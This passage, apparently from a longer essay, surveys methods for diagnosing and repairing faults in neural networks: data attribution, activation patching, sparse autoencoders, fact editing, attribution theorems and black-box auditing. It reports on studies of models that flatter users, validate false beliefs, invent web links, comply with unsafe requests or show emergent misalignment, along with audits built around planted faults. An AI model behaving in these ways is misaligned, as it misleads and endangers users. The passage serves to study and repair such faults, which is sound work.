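Bhalla and colleagues then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on Dolci and measured how its internal features changed. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (an R² of 0.9), and the second version's for 58%. They attribute the lower figure to rare prompts, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures are for prompts from Dolci, and the predictions and measurements came from the same autoencoder. The results therefore show that the method predicts changes in features, but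 not that every written description of a feature is correct.

Some descriptions also passed a separate test. The first version indicated that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and on standard safety tests the model resisted harmful requests less well after training. The second version pointed to flattering responses to speculative physics, fan fiction with objectionable content, knowledge of which benchmark a question came from, and web links on sensitive subjects that were almost always invented. All four became more common after training. The researchers did not need to name any of these faults in advance, whereas the developers in the 2022 study would have had to. But the method can find only what the autoencoder represents, and someone still has to decide which of the many differences are faults.

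They tried four kinds of repair. Data filtering removes the examples, or only the words, that carry the unwanted behaviour. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour, so that the model associates it with the instruction and doesn't adopt it in general. Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards the behaviour during training, for a similar reason. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the behaviour from the reward that the model is trained to increase. For example, suppose a preferred response has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 4, while a rejected one has a reward of 3 and a flattery score of 1. Subtracting half of each flattery score leaves rewards of 3 and 2.5, which reduces the more flattering response's advantage from 2 to 0.5.

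Bhalla and colleagues first planted faults by rewriting about 5% of the data to teach the model a trait such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. The repairs greatly reduced these traits, but removing single words worked less reliably for traits like formality, which run through a whole response, than for mentions of goblins.

Naturally occurring faults were harder to repair. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold type, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emojis. They also compared repairs for weakened resistance to harmful requests, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping much of the accuracy gained in training. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

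For the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, the best repair reduced each one on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. The fan fiction case suggests why. The researchers had correctly identified examples that taught the behaviour, but those examples were not its only source. When they removed them from the preference data, training still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training. They suspect that the model had already learned to write such stories at that stage, and that other, related preference data then reinforced the behaviour.

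## Locating faults inside a neural network

When repairing the data isn't enough, as in the fan fiction case, a developer can look for the part of the trained network that produces the behaviour and try to change it directly.

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of the text. The model's layers add to this list one after another. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. A fault could lie in any of these parts, or in how several of them work together.

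### Copying activity from one run to another

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for people who are not experts, explains it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", the clean prompt, and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", the corrupted prompt. It answers "Rome".
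3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activation with the stored one from the clean run. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the answer with those of the first two runs.
5. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

In activation patching, the corrupted prompt supplies the foil, the unstated alternative in a why-question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how strongly the choice of this prompt affects which parts of the model are found. Suppose we want to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" helps to find the parts that process the landmark. Copying them from a run on the Italian version of the original sentence finds the parts that track the language, and these may be unrelated to the Colosseum's location.

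To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They turn this difference into a recovery score:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the score is (2.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.7. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

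The 0.7 shows that the copied activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks and that later layers use it, but not that 70% of the fact is stored there. An activation in a late layer already contains the results of earlier layers, so copying it can restore the answer even if the model retrieved the fact in a much earlier layer. For the same reason, the scores for different places don't have to add up to 1.

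A high score also doesn't show that the model needs this activation. To test that, a developer has to patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run and checking whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an invented circuit, a group of parts that together complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination of the two words.

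In the corrupted run, both words are random. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A developer who patched only in this direction would find the neuron and miss the head. Patching in the opposite direction finds both, because corrupting the head's output in the clean run breaks the completion.

The opposite direction can understate a component's importance, because a network may contain backups. If either of two heads can do a job, corrupting one of them changes little. Researchers have found backup heads that become active only when the usual head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, corrupting a head that adds 10 points to a logit would lower the logit by only about 3 points.

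### How the measurement can mislead

A patch can raise the recovery score without helping the model answer correctly. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that it gives "Paris" and "Rome" the same logit. The logit difference rises from −1 to 0, so the score is (0 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.2, although the model is no better at identifying the Eiffel Tower's city. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the two logits separately.

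Using probabilities instead can make two parts that contribute equally look very unequal, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how likely the answer was before. Counting only whether the top answer changes is worse for exploring a network, since it gives all the credit to whichever part happens to cause the change.

The result also depends on how the developer corrupts the prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower" instead of replacing the name with another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using the model GPT-2 XL and patching five neighbouring MLPs at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves facts there, but the peak hardly stood out when they replaced the names. Across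 different numbers of patched layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

The researchers suspect that noise puts the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. In a smaller model, noise made one attention head seem to worsen performance on a grammatical task, although earlier work had shown that the head helps. But on some arithmetic tasks, the replaced prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did. A developer who finds a peak with only one kind of corruption should check it with the other before changing anything in that layer.

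After finding some suspected parts, the developer can test them together. She leaves their activations as they are and replaces all the others with activations from corrupted runs. If the behaviour persists on a wide range of prompts, the suspected parts are enough to produce it. Some of them may still contribute nothing, because a smaller group might also pass the test.

### Internal features that people can name

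Patching might locate a fault at layer 16 on the last token of a name, but the activation there is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers that carry many kinds of information. If networks store features in overlapping directions, as work on superposition suggests, no single number will correspond to a single concept.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from f:

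f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of adjustable numbers, b₁ and b₂ are lists of them, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts these numbers to make the autoencoder rebuild x accurately while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one internal feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. Training favours using the third alone because fewer features are active. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), real autoencoders commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and typically less than 1% are active at a time.

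The autoencoder gives each feature a direction but no name, so people name it by reading the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Because there are so many features, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions, and often have another grade them. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to check this process for 16,384 features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The experts judged 45% to 51% of the features to be well explained and classed 43% to 47% as noise, meaning that the texts had no coherent pattern.

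These percentages are rough, because each expert categorised only about 100 features by hand and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest. The percentages are still a good reason to treat the name of an internal feature as a guess. A feature that seems to stand for mathematics may also have arbitrary gaps, because another feature activates on some mathematical words instead.

### Ranking two million suspects

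A developer could test each feature by resetting it to its average strength and running the model again, but this would take 2 million runs for an autoencoder with 2 million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead estimate the results from the gradient in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on an OpenAI blog. They call an internal feature a "latent".

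They start from the loss on a completion, which is high when the model finds that completion improbable. If resetting a feature to its average would raise the loss, the feature was helping to produce the completion. The estimated rise is

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g is calculated as in influence functions, but for the numbers in the activation instead of the parameters. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the products.

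Suppose a model sometimes agrees with a user's false belief and sometimes gives a better answer to the same prompt. On that prompt, a feature is 3 units above its average. Each extra unit lowers the loss on the agreeing answer by 0.4, so resetting the feature to its average would raise that loss by about 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Each extra unit lowers the loss on the better answer by only 0.1, which gives an estimate of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The feature therefore favours the agreeing answer by 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. A feature that only helps the model write good English would lower both losses about equally, so the difference would be near zero and the feature would not be suspected.

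The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the feature moves from its current value to its average. If the effect has levelled off at the current value, the gradient is close to zero even when removing the feature would change the loss a lot. A feature with a low score could therefore still be responsible for the fault.

Attribution graphs show how chains of features, rather than single features, contribute to a model's output. The nodes are input tokens, internal features and possible outputs, and each arrow represents an estimate of how strongly one node influences the next. A developer can trace a wrong answer back to the features that promoted it, then to whatever activated those features, and then to words in the prompt. A ranking of features alone would not show these intermediate steps.

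Anthropic's researchers publish such graphs in the online Transformer Circuits Thread and acknowledge the graphs' limits. They calculate each graph from a replacement model, which is easier to interpret than the original but imitates it imperfectly. An error in the graph may therefore come from the replacement, so the developer has to confirm each suspicion by intervening on the original. The researchers also write that their published examples are success cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

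### From a bad answer to a suspected cause

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied their ranking to a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Because the fault was intermittent, the same prompt could produce both a bad answer and an acceptable one. They collected 148 such pairs, calculated how much each feature favoured the bad answer over the acceptable one, and kept the 100 highest-scoring features.

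The leading suspect was a feature labelled "provocative". The words it promotes most directly include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments. Neither fact shows that the feature had anything to do with agreeing too readily, and few people would have suspected this feature from that symptom.

The 100 suspect features were tested with activation steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracts it while the model writes. Subtracting many of the features made the faulty model's answers more appropriate. Adding them to a separate model without the fault made its answers worse. Adding the provocative feature had the largest effect, raising undesirable validation by 40%.

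In the other case, the fault had a known cause. A model trained to give inaccurate health information also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Using 35 pairs of answers, the method ranked the same provocative feature first. Adding that feature to a well-behaved model raised misaligned behaviour by 53%, again the largest effect.

OpenAI had earlier compared a model before and after harmful training, looked for the features that changed most, and found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had weakened most and found several related to a helpful assistant that supported good behaviour. Such comparisons need a version of the model without the fault, and the features that change most may not cause the symptom. In both of Dupre la Tour and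 Mossing's cases, their ranking found more features that could steer the behaviour than a ranking by change in strength did.

There is good evidence that these features affect the behaviour, since the researchers intervened on them and compared the results with those for random features. But the same researchers proposed the candidate features and ran the tests, and the grader was GPT-5, a model from their own company. They report how steering changed the graded behaviour, but not its effect on the model's other abilities. A developer who permanently suppressed the provocative feature might also make the model worse at discussing politics.

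In the health case, the model misbehaved because its training included inaccurate information. The provocative feature is only part of how that training affected the model's behaviour on other subjects. Suppressing the feature might stop the general misbehaviour but leave the bad health advice in place. Correcting the data and retraining could remove both, if the developer still has the original model.

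Neither case involved repairing a model in public use. Developers do study the internals of such models. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which analysed the model's internal activations. But an audit can reveal a problem without showing that the internal analysis led to a better repair.

Repairs are easier to demonstrate when the developer has built the network so that people can correct its intermediate steps. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts chosen by experts, then calculates its output from those estimates alone. Lee and colleagues describe a model for knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues built in 2020. Its assessments of arthritis improved significantly when experts corrected its concept estimates. However, someone has to choose and label the concepts before training, and a set made for knees is of little use for another task.

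### Is the place to look also the place to repair?

In 2022, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model, based on the idea that a developer should repair a network where the fault is. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where models store facts. On average, the effects were largest in early and middle layers, so ROME rewrites part of one MLP in that range.

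Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where causal tracing shows the largest effect. For each fact, they measured the size of the tracing effect at a given layer and how well an edit at that layer worked.

Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise, then restores activations from the clean run. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the name lowers this to 0.001, and restoring activations brings some of it back. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns, which is the recovery score calculated from probabilities. If the probability rose to 0.462, the effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

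They scored the edits in a similar way. Each edit tried to replace a true fact with a false one, such as a different city for the Space Needle. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The experiment covered 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse when tracing located more of the fact in that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

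Nearly every edit worked, which partly explains the correlation. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This still doesn't support the original idea, because if an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success is no evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location. Hase and colleagues point out that many researchers had used successful edits as this kind of evidence without checking whether an edit elsewhere would have worked just as well.

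They then changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the true answer even when noise had been added to the subject. The tracing effect was now related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. A developer would have done best to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early or middle layer.

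Patching finds activations that carry a piece of information during one run, while editing changes the network's parameters so that future runs produce different results. In the example of the lender whose program counts savings once instead of twice, an applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 15 scores 85 instead of 100. The lender could correct her score by adding 15 points at the end, far from the faulty line of code, but 15 points would be too few for someone with savings of 30 and too many for someone with savings of 5.

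A repair therefore has to work on more than the case that revealed the fault. Hase and colleagues also used a paraphrase score, which measures whether an edit carries over to other wordings, and a neighbourhood score, which measures whether it leaves similar subjects unaffected. They report that their conclusion held for other measures of success, editing methods, models and datasets.

The main reply, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), agrees that the relationship is less simple than people had assumed, but argues that some ways of locating facts are better guides than others. It recommends identifying the parts where the model looks a fact up, before the fact enters the stream of activations that later layers read, and retraining only those parts. Edits to parts chosen in other ways may suppress the fact in one format but leave it available in another, such as a multiple-choice question, and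 a little further training may bring the fact back. The paper reports that edits at the point of lookup were more robust in both respects.

These findings are compatible. Hase and colleagues show that causal tracing poorly predicts where an edit will change an answer, while *Mechanistic Unlearning* claims that a different method predicts well where an edit will last. The location may hardly matter to a developer who only needs to correct one date, but it matters much more if she has to remove dangerous knowledge that users will try to extract by rephrasing their questions. She should then test whether her edit survives questions in other formats and some retraining, however she chose the location.

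### What a claim about a fault should predict

In ordinary software, a developer who attributes a fault to a line of code can predict what changing that line will do. Lee and colleagues ask for the same when someone attributes a fault to part of a neural network. The suspected part must be a stable unit with a causal role, interventions on it must have predictable effects, and there must be clear criteria for success and failure. Lee and colleagues describe three ways in which internal features fail to meet these requirements.

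A feature is non-specific if intervening on it changes several behaviours. The provocative feature is an example, because it affected both misaligned answers and undesirable validation. Non-specificity is a stronger objection to switching the feature off as a repair than to locating the fault in it. Similarly, a fault in a program can lie in one function even if many parts of the program call that function. But the developer cannot assume that switching the feature off will leave other behaviours unchanged.

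Inconsistent results cast more doubt on the diagnosis. Steering with the same feature can work on one prompt, fail on another and have unintended effects on a third. Features also depend on the texts that researchers use to find them. Lee and colleagues cite a feature linked to refusing harmful requests that was found with text formatted as a chat and no longer worked when the model processed ordinary web text. Testing a repair only on prompts like those that led to the diagnosis would miss such failures.

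The third problem is underdetermination, where several accounts fit the evidence equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male, with one neuron active whenever this happens. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is basing the gender on the profession, which is a bias worth repairing. If it stands for "male", the neuron only expresses the gender, and its activity isn't evidence of bias.

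To decide between these readings, we need to test a different kind of sentence, such as one about a male nurse. A neuron for "male" should respond to it and a neuron for "doctor" should not. Dupre la Tour and Mossing face a related difficulty. Many of their 100 features could steer the behaviour, so showing that one can doesn't establish that it caused any particular bad answer. Their ranking helps because it favours features that were active on the prompts in question, but it is an approximation.

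Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get "maybe" on the other two criteria. Concept bottleneck models produce falsifiable claims but not predictive ones, and maps of where a model's attention goes fail on all three criteria. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from the activations, rates best overall, with a pass on reproducibility and "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are judgements from a position paper, not measurements, but they give a developer a reason to ask for a new prediction before accepting a diagnosis.

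### Comparison with simpler repairs

A diagnosis can meet all these criteria and still not be worth the effort. If a model agrees with false beliefs, the developer could tell it not to in the prompt, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) on better answers, without knowing which internal feature was responsible. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers usually compare interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, using the same measures as other machine learning research.

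Comparisons so far favour the simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. The commentary *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse on AxBench than even simple baselines. MIB, another 2025 benchmark, gave researchers their first common way to compare how well methods locate circuits and the variables that a model calculates with.

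AxBench measures how well methods control a model, so it doesn't show that the explanations behind the weaker methods were wrong. An instruction can stop a model from agreeing with a user's false beliefs without removing the tendency from the network, and the behavior may return when a user phrases a request in an unexpected way. The developer would then want to know what produces it. But anyone who claims that an internal repair is more reliable than an instruction has to show that the repair holds on prompts where the instruction fails.

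For the model that validated users' beliefs, a fair test would compare three versions: one with the provocative feature suppressed, one with an added instruction, and one fine-tuned on the 148 acceptable answers. The developer would try all three on new prompts and count how often each still endorsed a false belief and how often it refused to agree with a true one. The second count is needed because a model that contradicted every user would never endorse a false belief. Orgad and colleagues would also run standard benchmarks to check that unrelated abilities are intact, and repeat the test on other models to see whether the diagnosis holds there too.

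## Whether direct testing can replace explanation

To compare the three versions of the model that validated users' beliefs, a developer has to ask them questions and count the bad answers, but she doesn't have to know why any of them behaves as it does. Krishnan thinks the same is true of most purposes for which people want explanations. As Buijsman reports it, her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

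1. People want explanations of a model as a means to some other end, such as justified trust in its outputs.
2. There is another way to reach each of these ends.
3. Therefore, a model doesn't have to be explainable for people to use it responsibly.

She defends the second premise for each goal in turn. For trust, she points to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. To prevent discrimination, developers can measure outcomes for different groups and examine the training data.

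Krishnan's third case is a doctor who has to weigh a model's diagnosis against the doctor's own. If the two agree, the diagnosis is more likely to be right when they relied on different signs, but when they relied on the same signs, their agreement mainly suggests that the doctor is interpreting those signs well. People can find out which signs the model uses by examining its training data and testing it, without following the steps of its calculation. Krishnan acknowledges that scientists may need more than this when they use a model to discover causes, and that the public may reject opaque models even where trust would be justified.

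The philosopher London makes a similar case from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, while some treatments based on convincing theories turned out to harm patients. London concludes that we should choose models as we choose treatments, by how well they perform in trials. Buijsman replies that a diagnostic model is more like a doctor than a drug, and a doctor can say why she prescribed aspirin even if she can't say how it works. This answers only part of London's argument, because her reason may simply be that aspirin worked for similar patients, which is an appeal to tested performance.

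### Asking the model

For advice, direct testing means running the model on the plan. If the refused applicant thinks she can reach an income of 60 and savings of 20, the lender can enter those figures and see that she would score 100. She could try a dozen plans this way without anyone explaining the refusal. The test doesn't show whether her savings will reach 20 or whether the lender will still be using the same model, but neither does a counterfactual explanation.

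In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how many planted faults an auditor could find through queries alone. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict patients' six-month outcomes from 25 features, then made three faulty copies of each model. One kind of fault underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third added an implausible jump in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

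The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which could send inputs to the model it was auditing, read the predictions and do calculations. It was told to list problems, but not that faults had been planted. It found the fault in 69 of 72 runs. The task didn't need a language model, since a script found all 24 faults, but Liu and Yang had written the script knowing which three kinds of fault to look for.

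The auditor also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real jumps too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. A developer would therefore have to check every report, though this only takes more queries.

### What an attribution score leaves open

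The case for direct testing is stronger if the explanations it would replace are unreliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the most common attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing at answering questions about what a model does near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score.

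Both methods compare the input with a baseline, which may be a single reference input or the whole training set. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the model's slope for each feature along the way, and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved. SHAP switches features from their baseline values to their actual ones and measures how much each switch changes the output, averaged over the combinations of other features that could already have been switched. The proof uses two properties that the methods share:

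- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

The loan rule illustrates both. Measured against an applicant who has nothing, the refused applicant has scores of 50 for income and 30 for savings. These add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants, 80 − 0. The savings score would still be 30 if the model used only savings.

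The scores become misleading when a function curves. Suppose a model with one feature outputs f(x) = 1 − (x − 0.5)². The output is 0.75 at the input, x = 1, and −1.25 at the baseline, x = −1, so completeness requires a score of 0.75 + 1.25 = +2. Someone might conclude that raising x would raise the output. But the function peaks at 0.5 and is already falling at 1, so raising x to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.64. With a baseline of 0, where the output is also 0.75, the score would be zero, although the output still changes when x moves slightly from 1.

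People do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who studied the rules for who may join cancer trials and took scores near zero to show that a rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of how well a treatment worked.

The theorem covers every way of reading the scores. Suppose a user has to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature near some input, and sees only the scores. Let p be the chance that her method of deciding is right about the rising model it handles worst, and q the same chance for falling models. Then

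p + q ≤ 1

She could do as well by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit applies if she wants to know whether the model responds to the feature at all.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any function in a class rich enough to include ones that behave in either way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The scores do give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

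The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same score. Suppose two lenders' models use only income, measured in thousands, and the baseline is an income of zero. The first model's output equals income. The second model's output rises from 0 to 55 as income rises from 0 to 45, then falls by one point for each further thousand. Both models return 50 for an income of 50 and 0 for no income, so income scores 50 in both. But raising income from 50 to 55 increases the first model's output to 55 and reduces the second's to 45. Any method that uses only the score must treat the two models alike, so being right more often about one makes it wrong more often about the other.

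Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair always exists. They build each model as a sum of functions, one per feature, so linearity means that a feature's score depends only on its own function. Completeness then makes the score equal to that function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. They can therefore choose any behaviour near the input, then adjust the function farther from the input until its average gives whatever score they want.

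### How often the scores are wrong

The theorem is about the worst case, and the networks people train might not be that bad. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone (a kind of shellfish), and three were standard image collections. For 20 examples per network, they asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, which an applicant needs to know. They also asked whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to a developer looking for spurious features.

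They found the true answers by direct testing. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, moved the feature up or down in each copy by as much as a tenth of its range, and ran the model on the copies. They then checked how well the attribution scores predicted the results.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients (the model's slopes at the input), LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at nearby inputs, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients give the right answer for small enough changes, whatever the model does elsewhere, but a user can't tell from the gradient how small the changes must be.

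Finding the true answer took 20 runs of the model per feature. For the tables, SHAP averaged over 100 training examples and 500 sets of features, which takes far more runs and gave a worse answer. This is good evidence for Krishnan's second premise, as long as the user can state her question precisely, but it is evidence against only two attribution methods. The theorem doesn't apply to counterfactuals or rules, because they describe what happens when the input changes.

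### Knowing what to vary

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs direct testing needs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark. She is looking for an effect of at least 1% on the output from changes of up to 5% in the pixels, and she knows that the output never changes faster than the input. If the watermark is a single pixel, their formula gives each random change at least a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five changes have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). If the watermark covers ten pixels that may act together, the chance per change falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and she needs roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of finding the effect.

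A computer can run a small classifier 20,000 times quickly, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The developer therefore can't search a whole photograph this way and has to suspect a particular part of it first. The stroke models were easier to audit because they had only 25 features with familiar meanings, and each planted subgroup depended on at most three conditions.

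Lee and colleagues give an example of a simple test that someone still had to think of. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Models did well on popular datasets, but researchers discovered that models could often give the right answer with one of the sentences hidden. The models must have been using some other clue, such as the wording of the remaining sentence. Lee and colleagues observe that people usually find such shortcuts by chance or intuition.

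Even the right query may not show whether the model has a fault. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model is meant to predict. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from the reading on a scale. If heavier people don't wear heavier clothes, the weight of the clothes alone is no guide to body weight, but the model needs it to correct the reading. Changing the clothing weight in a query changes the estimate, so a developer might wrongly call clothing weight a spurious feature and remove it.

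A query tests only the model, so it can't show whether the model is right about the world. In the models without planted faults, Liu and Yang's auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships, such as one in which a feature seemed to raise the risk. Only 11% of them held for patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

### When a test is an explanation

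Suppose the lender enters an income of 70, the model approves the application, and the lender tells the applicant. She now has a counterfactual explanation, which meets Woodward's condition. If she tries more values and works out that savings count twice as much as income, she has a better explanation. Krishnan's substitute for explanation includes testing which features a model responds to, so people who use this substitute will often end up with what Woodward would call an explanation.

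The same happened in Liu and Yang's experiment. The auditor listed problems and also wrote a formula to imitate each model. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and, on average, accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. When Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the internal numbers of two neural networks, its formulas improved only from 94.7% to 95.1%. These two networks had no planted faults, so the comparison doesn't show whether the numbers would have helped the auditor find one.

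Krishnan's argument is therefore best understood as an objection to a narrower demand, that people be able to follow the steps of a model's calculation. That objection is convincing for many purposes, including most advice. It doesn't show that people can do without knowing how a model's output depends on its input, because the alternatives she recommends are partly ways of finding that out.

We can also use testing to check explanations. Durán and Jongsma, two other critics whom Buijsman discusses, argue that an explanation tool can't justify trust in a model because we would first need a reason to trust the tool, and then a reason to trust that reason. Buijsman replies that we can avoid this regress by running the model to check whether a counterfactual is true, which requires no further explanation. A simplified imitation of a model is harder to check because it may match the model on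 the inputs someone tried and differ on others.

### Judging one output

Buijsman's main reply to Krishnan is that a generally reliable model can still be wrong about a particular case. Models tend to do worse on unusual cases, so a doctor would like to know whether to believe a particular diagnosis. Krishnan could answer that software can detect unusual cases without explaining anything. But as Buijsman points out, such software can't distinguish the unusual cases the model handled sensibly from those where it made a gross mistake. An expert who could see the basis for the output might be able to.

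He makes a similar point about disagreements. If a doctor and a model look at the same signs and reach different conclusions, knowing which signs they used doesn't show who is more likely to be wrong. Two doctors who disagreed would ask each other for reasons. Agreement can be misleading too, since a model that shares a doctor's bias will confirm her biased judgement.

Buijsman largely accepts Krishnan's view that measuring outcomes and examining the data are mostly enough to deal with discrimination. He adds that these methods may not catch every problem in practice, and Krishnan herself calls interpretability "one tool among many". He also lists purposes that her argument doesn't cover, such as contesting a decision, holding someone accountable and debugging.

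These replies show that explanations could be useful in ways that tests are not, but they don't show that the explanations we have now are. Buijsman accepts that whether people spot more mistakes when they know the reasons for an output is partly an empirical question. He also says he hasn't given a positive argument for requiring explanations, and that whether to require them depends on how serious a mistake would be. The Adebayo tests are discouraging, since most of the explanations did not help people detect a fault they had not been told about.

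Someone who accepts most of Krishnan's argument might still keep explanations as sanity checks. A developer would glance at a few heat maps for anything absurd, such as a classifier that recognizes tanks by the sky, and leave the rest to testing. The philosopher Robbins, whose argument Buijsman also reviews, would object that she can recognize an absurd reason only if she already knows which reasons are good, in which case she could program those directly instead of using machine learning. This doesn't follow, because people can recognize a cat, and tell when someone else has recognized one for the wrong reason, without being able to write down rules for doing so.

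More seriously, a sanity check that finds nothing absurd is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. As the bending function showed, a score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Heat maps are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for deciding that no test is needed.

### Auditors with different access

Krishnan's second premise is partly a prediction that people who can only test a model will do about as well as people who can also study its internals. Researchers can check this prediction by planting a fault in a language model and giving auditors different tools to look for it.

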